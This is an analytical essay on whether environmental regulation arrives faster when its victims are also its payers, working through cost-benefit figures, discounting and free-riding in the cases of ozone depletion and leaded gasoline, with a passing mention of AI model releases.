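# Does environmental regulation come faster when the harm falls on those who pay for it? Ozone, lead, acid rain, climate change and AI

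## Who is harmed, who pays and how to measure the overlap

Environmental regulation limits activities that pollute air, water or soil. It usually costs somebody money, such as a factory that has to install a filter, a driver who pays more for fuel, or a taxpayer. Governments have adopted such limits at very different speeds. They agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer thirteen years after the first scientific warning, but they have negotiated over greenhouse gases since the early 1990s and still do not have the problem under control.

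According to one explanation, voters and officials restrain an activity sooner when it hurts the voters themselves, their families or their fellow citizens. The economist Christopher Knittel argued in a 2019 article for the Los Angeles Times that elected officials are readier to curb pollution that does its damage nearby, because the people it hurts elect them. A restraint is any rule or choice that limits a harmful activity, such as a ban, a phase-out or an emission cut. Its payers are the people who bear the cost, through prices, taxes, lost profit or benefits they give up. The same question arises about AI, where the restraint might be a slower release of new models and people disagree much more about who the victims would be.

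Most of the argument relies on four environmental cases. The first concerns the ozone layer, a band of gas that shields the planet from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, break it down. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which they phased out CFCs.

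Fuel companies added lead to gasoline to make it burn more efficiently, and the lead in exhaust fumes contributes to heart attacks, strokes and impaired mental development in children. Rich countries banned the fuel from the 1980s onwards, and sales ended worldwide in 2021, according to the BBC's *Climate change*, a short history of environmental crises.

Acid rain forms when sulfur dioxide, largely from coal-burning power plants, drifts on the wind and falls as acid that kills fish and damages trees. International agreements have mostly ended it in Europe and North America, along with a falling cap on emissions with tradable allowances in the United States.

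Climate change comes from greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas, which warm the whole planet wherever people release them. Regulation can also be reversed. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* reports that in February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its finding that these gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for federal limits on them.

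Sulfur dioxide and CFCs don't fit well with the simple claim that regulation comes faster when the harm falls on those who pay for it. Knittel counts sulfur dioxide as a local pollutant, but the BBC describes clouds of it traveling long distances and fish vanishing from Scandinavian rivers. CFCs cause global damage, as carbon dioxide does, but governments still curbed them, which Knittel attributes to cheap alternatives.

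### Three distances

A victim can be separate from a payer in three ways. They may be different people, even if they live on the same street. When a town orders a smelter to install a filter, for example, the owner loses profit and the neighbors breathe better air. The victim and payer may also live in different countries, or at different times, in which case one generation pays and a later one benefits.

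These distances vary independently. When American officials weighed limits on CFCs in the 1980s, they looked at projected skin cancer deaths up to 2165 (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Many of the people in that projection had not been born yet, but they would be Americans.

Sunstein's own argument is about countries. The United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that the cuts would have been worth making even if no other nation made them. But influential analyses of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, projected that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied. Sunstein concludes that a "purely domestic cost-benefit analysis" drove both decisions. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) similarly sorts countries by vulnerability and by the cost of cuts. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and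 the New York Times* (2019) adds that the industrialized countries that emitted CFCs lay at high latitudes, near the growing ozone holes, whereas the worst of climate change will probably fall on poorer countries at low latitudes.

Even when the same country is harmed and pays, the people harmed within it may not be the people who pay. A country can gain from a rule while the firms and customers who pay for it lose, and those firms may have influence with the minister. Sunstein acknowledges this and says that one still has to specify how a national interest comes to constrain what a government does.

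The gap between those who pay and those who are harmed may be hardest to close when they belong to different generations. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, separates the spread of climate harm across space from its spread across time. Countries can in principle act together, but people who live a century apart cannot. Gardiner assumes that governments favor the people now alive, whereas the usual analysis assumes that each government represents its present and future citizens in perpetuity. Under Gardiner's assumption, the present generation enjoys cheap energy and passes most of the damage on, and the next generation faces the same temptation as soon as it comes to power.

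Politics depends on the overlap people perceive, which can differ from the overlap that exists. Sunstein's explanation depends only on what officials believed at the time, so it would hold even if the forecasts behind Kyoto's bad reputation proved wrong. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta similarly expect that China would favor deeper emission cuts if it came to believe its low-lying coasts were more vulnerable, even if the sea itself had not changed. A *New York Times* editorial explained slow climate policy partly by the lack, until recently, of obvious damage to people's lives. Legal Planet objects that skin cancer from ozone loss also lay in the future, but felt more real because almost everyone in a rich country knows somebody who has died of cancer, while few know anybody who has died of rising seas. Psychologists call this sense of remoteness psychological distance.

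### Adding up gains and losses

To work out what share of a policy's benefits goes to the people who pay for it, one first needs an estimate of the total benefits. Governments get this from cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money and compares them. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of definitions for the public, measures the gains by what people would pay for lower risks and other improvements. People bear the costs through higher taxes or, more commonly, higher prices. A policy passes the test if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

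Some people will lose from a policy that passes a benefit-cost test. The test requires that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but it doesn't make them do so. EPA says that the test leaves out how benefits and costs fall on different people. The overlap claim depends on that information, so it has to come from elsewhere. Passing the test also doesn't settle the matter in law. Only one federal environmental statute, on drinking water, explicitly calls for a formal benefit-cost analysis, and some statutes forbid it, though presidents have required or encouraged it since the early 1980s.

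Prevented deaths enter the sum at the value of a statistical life. In EPA's example, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That would prevent one death on average, and the $10 million they would pay in total is the value of a statistical life. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death. Economists infer such values from ordinary choices, like buying a smoke detector or a safer car. EPA's default figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year.

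Analysts give less weight to benefits that arrive later, which is called discounting. They multiply a benefit that arrives in t years by 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. Over long periods, the choice of r can affect the result more than anything else. EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) give the example of a $5 billion benefit. If it arrives in 30 years, it is worth $2.06 billion today at 3% and $657 million at 7%. If it arrives in 100 years, it is worth $260 million at 3% and $5.8 million at 7%.

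Analysts commonly set the discount rate with the formula r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is the preference for having well-being sooner, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 3%. EPA notes that nobody can observe ρ directly, so analysts must assume or calibrate it. For benefits within a lifetime, they can base the rate on the choices people make about their own money, but across generations, one group of people is deciding how much weight to give another's welfare.

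Discounting lowers the present value of a distant benefit but doesn't change who receives it. Even at a discount rate of zero, a benefit that arrives in 150 years gives nothing directly to the people who pay today.

Official totals also depend on whose gains analysts include. The 2003 US guidance, Circular A-4, contrasts effects on "citizens and residents" with effects beyond the country's borders. The Office of Management and Budget's *Draft Circular A-4 Preamble* called this wording potentially unclear. In 2023 the office issued a new version that gave analysts more room to count effects abroad. It also lowered the default discount rate from 3% to 2%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The lower rate alone raises the $260 million in EPA's example to about $690 million. The office rescinded the new version in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text, according to *Comparing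 the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Official estimates can also leave out victims at home. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that EPA will stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution, and will consider only the cost to industry. The official benefit of a limit can therefore be zero even when the pollution harms a great many people in the country.

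### The payers' share

Let B be the total benefit of a restraint to everyone, and C its cost. Let s be the payers' share, the fraction of B that goes to the people who pay. The restraint serves the payers when

sB > C.

If B = 100 and s = 0.1, the payers receive 10. If the restraint costs 5, they have a net gain of 5. If it costs 20, they lose 10, although the world as a whole still gains 80. The payers gain only if s exceeds C/B, which is 0.05 when the restraint costs 5 and 0.2 when it costs 20.

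The rule describes only self-interest, but people also pay for the good of others. EPA cites studies in which people offer to pay more for a safety measure when it also protects others, and Sunstein points to the billions that the United States spends on foreign aid. The rule also does not predict when regulation will come, so the claim about speed further assumes that a wider margin between sB and C brings regulation sooner and that the payers or their representatives decide.

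The same numbers can illustrate free riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose each of ten equal countries can cut pollution at a cost to itself of 20, and each cut yields a benefit of 100, spread evenly over all ten. A country that cuts alone pays 20 and gets back 10. If all ten cut, each pays 20 and receives 100. Yet whatever the others do, each country is 10 better off if it does not cut. Gardiner describes pollution between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them prefer general restraint to none but each would rather be the exception.

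An agreement helps because it adds payers, which raises s, the share of the harm that falls on them. When one country acts alone, s is 0.1. When all ten act, every victim is in a paying country and s is 1. Even a partial agreement can leave its members better off. If three countries cut together, each pays 20 and receives 30, while the other seven receive 30 for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that such subgroups can gain from providing a good for everyone but face a collective action problem of their own. In the example, any one of the three would do better by dropping out while the other two kept cutting. If each cut cost 5 instead of 20, every country would gain by cutting alone and would do so without a treaty. Sunstein says much the same of the United States and CFCs.

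A side payment is money or technology given to a party that would otherwise lose by joining an agreement. Suppose ten countries each gain 10 when one of them spends 20 on cutting pollution. The country that makes the cut loses 10, but the other nine gain 90 in total, so they could pay it 11 and still be 79 ahead. This works only if the countries that are harmed have money or technology to offer. According to Legal Planet, wealthy countries could in effect pay developing ones not to build up a CFC industry in the ozone case. The likely victims of climate change are comparatively poor and cannot pay the rich emitters to stop.

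### Overlap and cost

When a restraint is cheap, the payers can gain from it even if they receive only a small share of the benefit. If the total benefit is B = 100, the payers' share is s = 0.1 and the cost is C = 5, they end up 5 ahead. They gain the same amount if s = 0.9 and C = 85. The overlap is nine times as large in the second case, but a government that follows the payers' interest has the same reason to act in both. Quick regulation is therefore poor evidence of overlap unless one also knows the cost.

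The economist Mancur Olson argued that no rational member of a large group will provide a good that everyone in it shares. *Paradox of Group Size* points out that his argument rests on an empirical hypothesis, that the total cost of the good exceeds the small fraction of the benefit any one member would get. Sometimes the cost is less than one member's share of the benefit, and that member gains by paying for everybody.

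A fair test of overlap would compare cases in which the cost is about the same but the victims differ, such as two similar power plants, one in the middle of a state and the other at its downwind edge. Ozone and climate change are a much worse pair, because they differ in cost as well as in victims. Daniel Magraw, in a comment on the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that the comparison plays down significant differences between the two problems, and doubted that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support it. His doubt about the method matters most when sB and C are close, because a different discount rate or value of a statistical life can then change which is larger.

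Three rival explanations need checking in every case. Regulation may have come faster because substitutes were cheap. Knittel and Anna Jones, an Antarctic scientist interviewed by the BBC, both suggest this when they contrast the ready alternatives to CFCs with the lack of equally easy ones for fossil fuels. An industry with few producers may also be easier to regulate, and Legal Planet notes that the few firms that made CFCs also made other chemicals and already had replacements on the way. Finally, a country's early action may change what later rules cost it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so by 1983 it could ask other countries to do the same at almost no new expense to itself.

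## Ozone depletion: skin cancer in the country that led the cuts

Ozone looks like the clearest case of a country acting because its own people were in danger, although the case is weaker when we consider which Americans would have died and when. In the mid-1970s the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs. It had a large light-skinned population at risk of skin cancer from ultraviolet light, and it led the negotiations for the treaty.

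### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine atoms that destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Other researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, and by one estimate, losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Nobody had yet measured any loss. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

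Even so, Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein. In 1977 Congress let EPA regulate substances that might harm the ozone layer and, through it, public health. The next year EPA banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Sunstein attributes the public's response to two things. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and doing without a spray can is no great hardship. We can't tell from this episode which mattered more, because both were present from the start.

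European governments had the same research and did much less. Industry there warned that tens of thousands of jobs were at stake, the public was fairly indifferent, and the European Community settled for voluntary codes. American enthusiasm later faded. Little happened in the first two years of the Reagan administration, and in 1982 members of the US delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. The same people were still at risk, but officials apparently took the risk less seriously.

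The paper that reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 estimated that 40% of the ozone there was lost between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the hole was as large as the United States. Molina later said that scientists had been lucky "that something really big happened", according to Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*. The hole convinced people that the chemistry was real, but it did not injure them, because it lay over a continent where hardly anybody lives.

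DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions in 1986, apparently because its work on substitutes was going well. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek a freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal that September. The United States had proposed cuts of 95% and the European Community a freeze. The treaty they agreed on required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989, cut it by 20% in 1993 and bring the total cut to 50% in 1998. It also froze the use of halons, related chemicals that put out fires, from 1992. In 1990, in London, governments agreed to phase out several CFCs.

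### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein's argument that the United States acted out of self-interest relies mainly on government figures. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compares a world without controls to one with the treaty, and to one where only the United States follows the treaty's terms. The amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars, and the health benefits are for people in the United States born before 2075.

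| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the United States follows it | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Sunstein concludes from these figures that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' participation raised its net benefit by $2,202 billion.

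The benefits are so large because EPA assumed that, without controls, CFC use would grow until 2050 and half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2075. The agency capped the loss at 50% because its model was not reliable beyond that. Cuts by the United States alone would mostly delay the loss, which would be about 10% instead of 16% in 2050 but would still reach 49% by 2100. Under the treaty, the loss would stay below 2%.

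Skin cancer deaths account for $3,440 billion of the $3,575 billion. EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million, but it valued a nonfatal case of the most common skin cancers at only a few thousand dollars and left out pain and suffering. Crops, fish, plastics and harbors added $58 billion, and cataracts $3 billion.

Sunstein also cites a rough worldwide estimate, from work that builds on a 1997 Canadian study, with a much lower ratio of benefits to costs. It puts the benefits through 2060 at about $1,130 billion and the costs at $235 billion. It includes 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide, less than a tenth of the number that EPA expected in the United States alone. EPA's projection runs about a century longer, and most of its avoided deaths come late. Both estimates favor the treaty, but the much higher American ratio depends on benefits to people who would live in the 22nd century.

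EPA finished its analysis in August 1988, eleven months after the treaty was signed in Montreal, so those exact figures can't have persuaded anyone to negotiate it. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a May 15 memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, is better evidence of what officials believed. In it, Moore asked for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the paper that officials were preparing. The memo estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born through 2075. It valued these at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

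The memo's case for further cuts was more cautious. Another 30% cut would prevent 78,700 more deaths, a benefit worth $106 billion. Moore thought it was justified on what was then known, but with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs. According to Sunstein, EPA wanted strict controls at the time, while the Office of Management and Budget doubted them. One participant later called the Council's study "a major break" in that dispute.

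### How many of the victims were alive

The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole, has said that people understood the link to skin cancer and that "we were talking about impacts in our own time". According to Science News, she thinks climate change lacks the same immediacy and personal impact. EPA grouped the projected victims by date of birth, so its projections can be used to check her claim about timing.

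The table shows the extra deaths in the United States from nonmelanoma skin cancers, which are common and seldom fatal. EPA expected about 1.8 million deaths from these cancers in the same population even with an intact ozone layer.

| Born | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1985 | 60,000 | 40,400 | 15,200 |
| 1986–2029 | 798,100 | 423,800 | 35,500 |
| 2030–2074 | 2,670,600 | 1,913,500 | 29,900 |
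| Total | 3,528,700 | 2,377,700 | 80,600 |

Without controls, only 1.7% of the deaths would be among people who were already alive, and three quarters would be among people born after 2029. This is because ozone loss starts slowly. EPA projected that it would reach 1% in 2000 and 4.6% in 2025, and become drastic only when most of the adults of 1985 were dead. Spread over ninety years, 60,000 deaths come to fewer than 700 a year.

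So the harm was not immediate, in that most of the victims were not yet alive to vote. People who were alive may still have had enough at stake to pay for the cuts out of self-interest. The calculation below tests this using only EPA's inputs, but EPA did not do the calculation itself.

Among people already alive, the treaty prevents 44,800 deaths from nonmelanoma cancers. It also prevents 4,200 from melanoma, which is rarer and deadlier, for a total of 49,000. EPA starts from $3 million per death, raises this value by 1.7% a year as incomes grow, and discounts at 2%. A death prevented in t years is therefore worth

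$3 million × (1.017/1.02)^t

today. The growth rate nearly cancels the discount rate. EPA assumes that nobody lives past 90, so the last people in this group die around 2075, when the value has shrunk to 77% of its starting level. That makes the 49,000 deaths worth at least $113 billion. Without any shrinkage they would be worth $147 billion. The treaty costs the United States $21 billion through 2075 if industry adapts quickly, and $40 billion if it adapts slowly.

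The living therefore gain roughly three to seven times what the treaty costs. They receive only 3% to 4% of the national benefit, but the cost is about 1% of that benefit or less, so they gain even if they are the ones who pay. They would also have gained if the United States had acted alone, which would have prevented 21,300 deaths among them, a benefit valued at $49 billion to $64 billion.

This estimate is low for three reasons. It leaves out about 2.6 million skin cancer cases and nearly 800,000 cataract cases that people alive at the time would avoid. It assigns them all costs through 2075, although people born later would pay some of those. EPA also had no time to include a March 1988 scientific review that found ozone depletion was getting worse.

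The discount rate matters more than any of these. At 6%, with the same growth in the value of life, a death prevented 50 years from now counts for 13% as much as one prevented today. If that were the average delay, the gain to the living would drop below $19 billion. The costs would also shrink, since they too are spread over decades, but the living would no longer clearly gain more than they paid.

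For all Americans born before 2075, the value of the deaths avoided is at least 86 times the treaty's cost at a 2% discount rate. EPA found that it was still about 12 times the cost at 6%.

The low rate was partly an ethical choice. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) argues that officials knew their economic analysis involved judgments about risk and about fairness between generations. They adopted a principle of "intergenerational neutrality", under which a death counts about the same whenever it happens. Under that principle, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favored regulation.

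Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, calculates how close EPA came to neutrality. In the agency's middle scenario, with the 2% rate and 1.7% growth, a life saved in 75 years counts for 0.80 of a life saved today. It counts for 0.02 in the low scenario and almost six in the high one. Viscusi sees no valid economic reason to favor later generations as the high scenario does.

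DeCanio's point complicates the self-interest explanation, because most of the trillions in EPA's table are gains to people who could not pay for the treaty or vote for it. Those gains are that large only because officials decided to give them nearly full weight. Sunstein accepts that this suggests some altruism toward future generations, but notes that they were future generations of Americans. Officials in the Reagan administration were apparently willing to consider the distant future, but mainly for their own country.

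The public had no such table, so people who gave up spray cans in the 1970s may well have believed they were protecting their own skin. Legal Planet's point that almost everyone knows somebody with cancer would explain why. Solomon may be right about how the danger felt, even though EPA expected almost all the deaths to come later.

### Which people and which countries

Many of the people who paid also escaped the main harm. EPA assumed that ozone loss would cause no skin cancer among non-white Americans, so in its figures they receive none of the $3,440 billion. They would share in smaller benefits, such as fewer cataracts, and EPA thought ultraviolet light might weaken the immune systems of people of any color, but it could not estimate by how much. But they would pay the same higher prices for refrigerators and car air conditioners as everyone else. This hardly mattered politically because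 the costs were small. Even the higher estimate, $40 billion over ninety years, comes to less than $200 for each American alive in 1985.

Britain is a harder case for the overlap explanation. Like the United States, it had a mostly light-skinned population vulnerable to skin cancer, yet it led the public opposition to controls. Sunstein attributes this largely to money. CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign exchange, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. A ban on CFC aerosols would also have cost Britain far more than the United States, where most of these products were already off the market.

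European officials also doubted the science and accused the Americans of scaremongering, and Sunstein acknowledges that they may not have understood how ozone loss would affect their own people. Britain may therefore have resisted because it expected high costs, because it expected little harm, or both. By 1990 the European Community wanted a firm timetable for ending all CFC use, and Imperial Chemical Industries had seen that it could make money from substitutes. British skin was just as vulnerable in 1985, so the change must have come from the expected cost, the evidence or the politics. The simple claim that victims' countries regulate first can't account for this reversal, but Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme allows for it because it considers the cost of cuts as well as vulnerability.

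The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in a 1997 paper that many other countries reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. Sunstein cites this as a sign that the cuts were in those countries' own interest, which would mean they needed no treaty to make them act. But he cautions in a footnote that governments and firms knew obligations were coming, and that the negotiations spread information and encouraged new technology. Some of the early cuts might therefore not have happened without the treaty.

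Developing countries had less to gain from cutting CFCs. Many had mostly dark-skinned populations, for whom the skin cancer risk was low. Developing countries also used few CFCs but expected to need more as they grew richer. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The negotiators responded by letting developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years and then giving them another ten to cut it by half.

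Rich countries also set up what is now the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. By Sunstein's account, the fund started with $400 million. That was far less than the $2,202 billion that the United States alone stood to gain from other countries' participation. The treaty also restricted its members' trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which put pressure on those countries to join. Eventually almost every country did, including many whose own populations faced little of the danger that had led the United States to act.

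### Whether the sums drove the decision

*Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012), a response to a newspaper article by Sunstein, says that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive role. In Grundmann's account, a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials from EPA, NASA, the State Department and the United Nations worked for strict controls despite White House resistance. The White House then made tactical mistakes that helped its opponents. American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face the same limits. In Europe, opposition weakened after the German Greens entered parliament, and Britain was outmaneuvered.

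Grundmann and Sunstein both rely heavily on *Ozone Diplomacy*, a history by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, and Sunstein took the remark about "a major break" from it. Their two accounts can be reconciled. A coalition could have worked for controls for years and still have needed the Council's memo to win an argument inside the administration in the spring of 1987. In that case the memo mattered at one step, and Sunstein gave it too much credit in his newspaper version.

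Sunstein's 2007 article already makes a more modest claim. Sunstein says that nations do not always follow cost-benefit analysis, and that interest groups can push them away from it. He argues that the formal analysis had a real role in the executive branch, while consumers, senators and companies informally reached a similar view that the cuts would be cheap and the danger was serious. He also quotes the economist James Hammitt, who judged that even a comparison without numbers would have supported regulation. The ban on aerosols supports this reading, since it came nine years before the memo.

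Grundmann's rival causes weaken the overlap explanation more than the dispute about the memo does. American firms that already faced limits at home would have wanted limits on their competitors regardless of who got skin cancer. Substitutes would also have made cuts easier regardless of who was harmed, and they arrived so quickly that countries beat their targets within years. Solomon and others at the meeting covered by Science News also stressed how few manufacturers made CFCs.

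The ozone case therefore gives the overlap explanation only moderate support. American officials believed their own country would gain, and said so before the treaty. But the cuts were so cheap that a small overlap was enough. People alive at the time would receive only a few percent of the total benefit, yet that share alone probably covered the cost of the cuts.

### Recovery

The cuts have worked. Since peaking around 2000, levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole. WMO (2026), the bulletin of the World Meteorological Organization, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010.

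The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

If current policies stay in place, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, lists the full 2026 assessment as due on December 31. If the 2022 dates hold, the youngest people EPA counted as already alive will be about 55 when the layer recovers over most of the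 world and 81 when it recovers over the Antarctic.

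## Leaded gasoline: harm to children at home, tolerated for fifty years

Leaded gasoline is the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the claim that regulation comes faster when the harm falls on those who pay for it. American drivers and their children breathed in the lead that American cars released. The harm fell on people alive at the time, and the United States could have stopped it without a treaty. Yet leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, and the federal government first limited its lead content in 1973.

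### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and other engineers at General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which allowed carmakers to build more powerful ones. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, traces what happened next through letters and newspapers. That October a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An official there advised against a government study, which might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

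The first known victims were workers. At a Standard Oil plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, five of the 49 workers died over a few days in October 1924, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. At a DuPont plant in the same state, there had been more than 300 cases of poisoning in two years. The men there called it "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects.

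After the deaths in Elizabeth, many cities and states, including New York City and Philadelphia, banned the sale of leaded gasoline. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. At least while the issue was front-page news, local governments were able to act on a suspicion of danger to their own residents, before anyone had shown that exhaust fumes hurt the public.

General Motors had meanwhile paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By the following summer, the bureau had to submit its manuscripts for "comment, criticism, and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive. The bureau's preliminary findings, released the day after the fifth worker died, described the danger to the public as remote. Professors at Harvard and Yale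 called the study inadequate, and one objected to its funding.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought supporters and critics of leaded gasoline together in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Most of the public health experts there thought a ban would require overwhelming evidence of harm. Still, the Ethyl Corporation agreed to suspend sales while a committee of scientists investigated, and production stopped for more than nine months.

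The committee studied 252 workers in Ohio. It compared 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline with 36 who did not, and 57 garage and filling station workers with 21 who handled only unleaded fuel. The remaining 61 worked in two factories with a lot of lead dust. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and it urged the government to continue the research.

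The Ethyl Corporation, not the government, paid for the later studies, and its consultant, Robert Kehoe, carried them out. According to Environmental History's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many committee members had thought their own study "half baked", but independent testing did not begin until the 1960s. Kovarik, in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, argues that companies financed friendly scientists to guard the criteria for lead's health effects, and falsely claimed that the additive had no alternative.

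### How the injury became visible

Industry's control of the research explains part of the delay, but the injury was also hard to see. A child who loses a few points of IQ does not look poisoned. Nobody can test children before and after giving them lead, as Bernard Goldstein, then EPA's head of research, pointed out in EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985). Children also took in lead from peeling paint and food cans, so a doctor who found it in a child's blood could not tell whether it came from cars. Researchers struggled to find unexposed children for comparison. In the late 1970s, 88% of American preschool children had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, a level at which researchers were beginning to find biochemical effects.

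Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician, wanted to measure children's past exposure to lead. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, and taking bone samples would have been painful, so he used baby teeth, which also accumulate lead and fall out on their own. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, he first compared 69 teeth from inner-city clinics in Philadelphia with 40 from the suburbs. The city teeth had nearly five times as much lead on average.

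Needleman and his colleagues then collected teeth from more than 2,100 first and second graders in two Massachusetts towns. They published the results as *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979). The 58 children with the most lead scored significantly lower on an intelligence test than the 100 with the least, and did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. None of the 39 other variables the researchers examined could explain these differences. Teachers rated the behavior of all the children, and the more lead a child's teeth contained, the more problems the teachers reported.

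These children had no diagnosed lead poisoning, so the study suggested that lead was harming many children whom doctors considered healthy. The lead industry responded with lawsuits and accusations of scientific misconduct, which The Pump Handle calls trumped-up. The study could not show how much of the lead came from gasoline, because teeth store lead from both paint and exhaust.

The evidence on gasoline came from a national health survey that measured blood lead in a large representative sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980. Average blood lead rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell over the four years as refiners put less lead in gasoline. In a 1983 paper, Joseph Annest and colleagues at the Public Health Service concluded that the decline in gasoline lead was the only reasonable explanation for the fall.

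Something else, such as lead in food, could have been declining at the same time. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) tested this in EPA's cost-benefit analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*. They added a general time trend to their statistical model, and it was not significant once they had accounted for gasoline. Allowing each survey location its own baseline changed the estimated effect of gasoline by only about 5%. The effect differed by less than 10% between men and women, adults and children, and large and small cities. They concluded that gasoline had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s. Experiments that tracked gasoline lead by its isotopes gave similar results.

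Both studies came after EPA set its first limits in 1973, so neither can explain why regulation began. One rival explanation is that new cars were about to have catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins, so the agency had to make sure drivers could buy unleaded gasoline. Another is that the government had new powers. In 1926 the committee could only suggest that the Surgeon General draft rules for the states to enforce, but the Clean Air Act later allowed EPA to ban a fuel additive that could reasonably be expected to endanger public health.

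The new evidence probably had more effect on the limits that followed. In 1982 EPA set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded fuel. In March 1985 it announced that it would cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July and 0.1 grams the following January, a 90% reduction in less than a year. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group, companies that profited from the additive tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985.

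### EPA's 1985 analysis

Schwartz and colleagues estimated the cost of the new limit with a computer model of the refining industry. They ran it once with the old limit and once with the new one, and took the difference. The table gives their results for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars. The items don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Effect of the limit in 1986 | Value |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
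| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefit without blood pressure | 1,924 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Total benefit with blood pressure | 7,821 |
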